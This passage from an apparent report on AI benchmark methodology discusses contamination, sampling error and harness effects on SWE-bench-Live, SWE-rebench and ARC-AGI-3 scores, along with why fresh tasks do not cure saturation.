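The rounds can also differ in difficulty, because nobody controls which bugs programmers fix in a given month. In SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files. A month with many small fixes would therefore raise scores. This agent's score still stayed fairly steady from quarter to quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. An operator can reduce the remaining variation by weighting the tasks so that small and large fixes count equally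 in every round.

The same agent solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents have overfitted to the older benchmark. As further evidence, they cite the agent's results on the new tasks: it solved 22.96% of those from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other projects. But this four-point gap could easily be chance, since the first group has only 216 tasks. Human reviewers also chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for their clarity, which could explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks.

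Fresh tasks from GitHub stay out of training data only briefly, because the fix is public before the round begins. SWE-rebench marks a score in red if any of the tasks are older than the model. An agent can still look up a recent fix during the run, so the operators turn off web search in Claude Code and Codex. Finished rounds become training material. By June 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) had published 860 past tasks with ready-made environments.

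Monthly rounds are also small. With 57 tasks, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about ±12 points from the choice of tasks. The leaderboard shows ±0.66, which covers only the variation between repeated runs. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the operators switched in 2026 to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May. This makes each round's scores more precise but leaves more time for the fixes to enter models' training data.

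### New handmade games

ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in an unfamiliar game on a grid of coloured squares without explaining the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 1% for that level.

The foundation made 25 of the games public and kept 110 private. It had tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts. At the foundation's figure of $12.78 per attempt, the testing cost about $37,000, not counting pay for the designers who spent months making the games. According to ARC Prize, five AI companies sponsored the work and an outside academic panel audits the scoring.

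The private games use different mechanics from the public ones by design. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the two earlier versions, the public and private puzzles were so alike that a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark.

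The new games were hard at first. ARC Prize's *Results* and the launch report show how quickly that changed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of the jump in September came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports results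 from both harnesses and labels each one.

The foundation seems to have used the same 55 private games for all of these scores, so scores from the same harness are directly comparable. But each test of a commercial model sends the games to its developer's servers, and OpenAI's servers had already received them during tests of earlier models. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the risk of a leak small, and nobody has shown that one occurred. The other 55 private games are for a separate competition, and the foundation shares them with very few partners. Testing on those games would be a useful check but would expose them in the same way.

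### Why a new draw does not cure saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. New cases of the same difficulty prevent systems from relying on memorised answers, but they don't fix saturation, because a system that has the skill will do just as well on them. In the power benchmark, one agent already scored full marks on all 41 hidden cases. If two agents would succeed on 99% and 99.5% of a task family, telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 2,300 cases each, and the difference may not matter.

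A finer measure can sometimes distinguish systems with similar scores. GPT-6 needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and about half as many on average. The scoring rule gives almost no extra credit for this, so a system twice as efficient as GPT-6 would score nearly the same, but publishing the number of actions would still show the difference.

Otherwise, the operator has to make the tasks harder. In *A²utoLPBench*, this only requires increasing the problem size, and DeepSeek-V4's score falls from 100% on small problems to 8.3% on the largest. But a harder test may measure something else. A problem with 40 products and 40 limits contains 1,600 numbers in its main table alone, and the benchmark's developers attribute many of the failures at that size to numerical precision. Scores on such a test are weaker evidence of whether a model can turn a business problem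 into equations.

Handmade benchmarks need a new design for each round. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best OpenAI score of 3% on its benchmark in May 2025, and by November 2026 that had risen to 95.8%. GPT-6 came close to the maximum on the successor after about half a year, and the foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. An operator who wants to connect an old scale to a harder one should run several systems on both while some of them still score in the middle of each. Once every available system scores near the top of the old test and the bottom of the new one, the results give almost no information about how the two scales relate.
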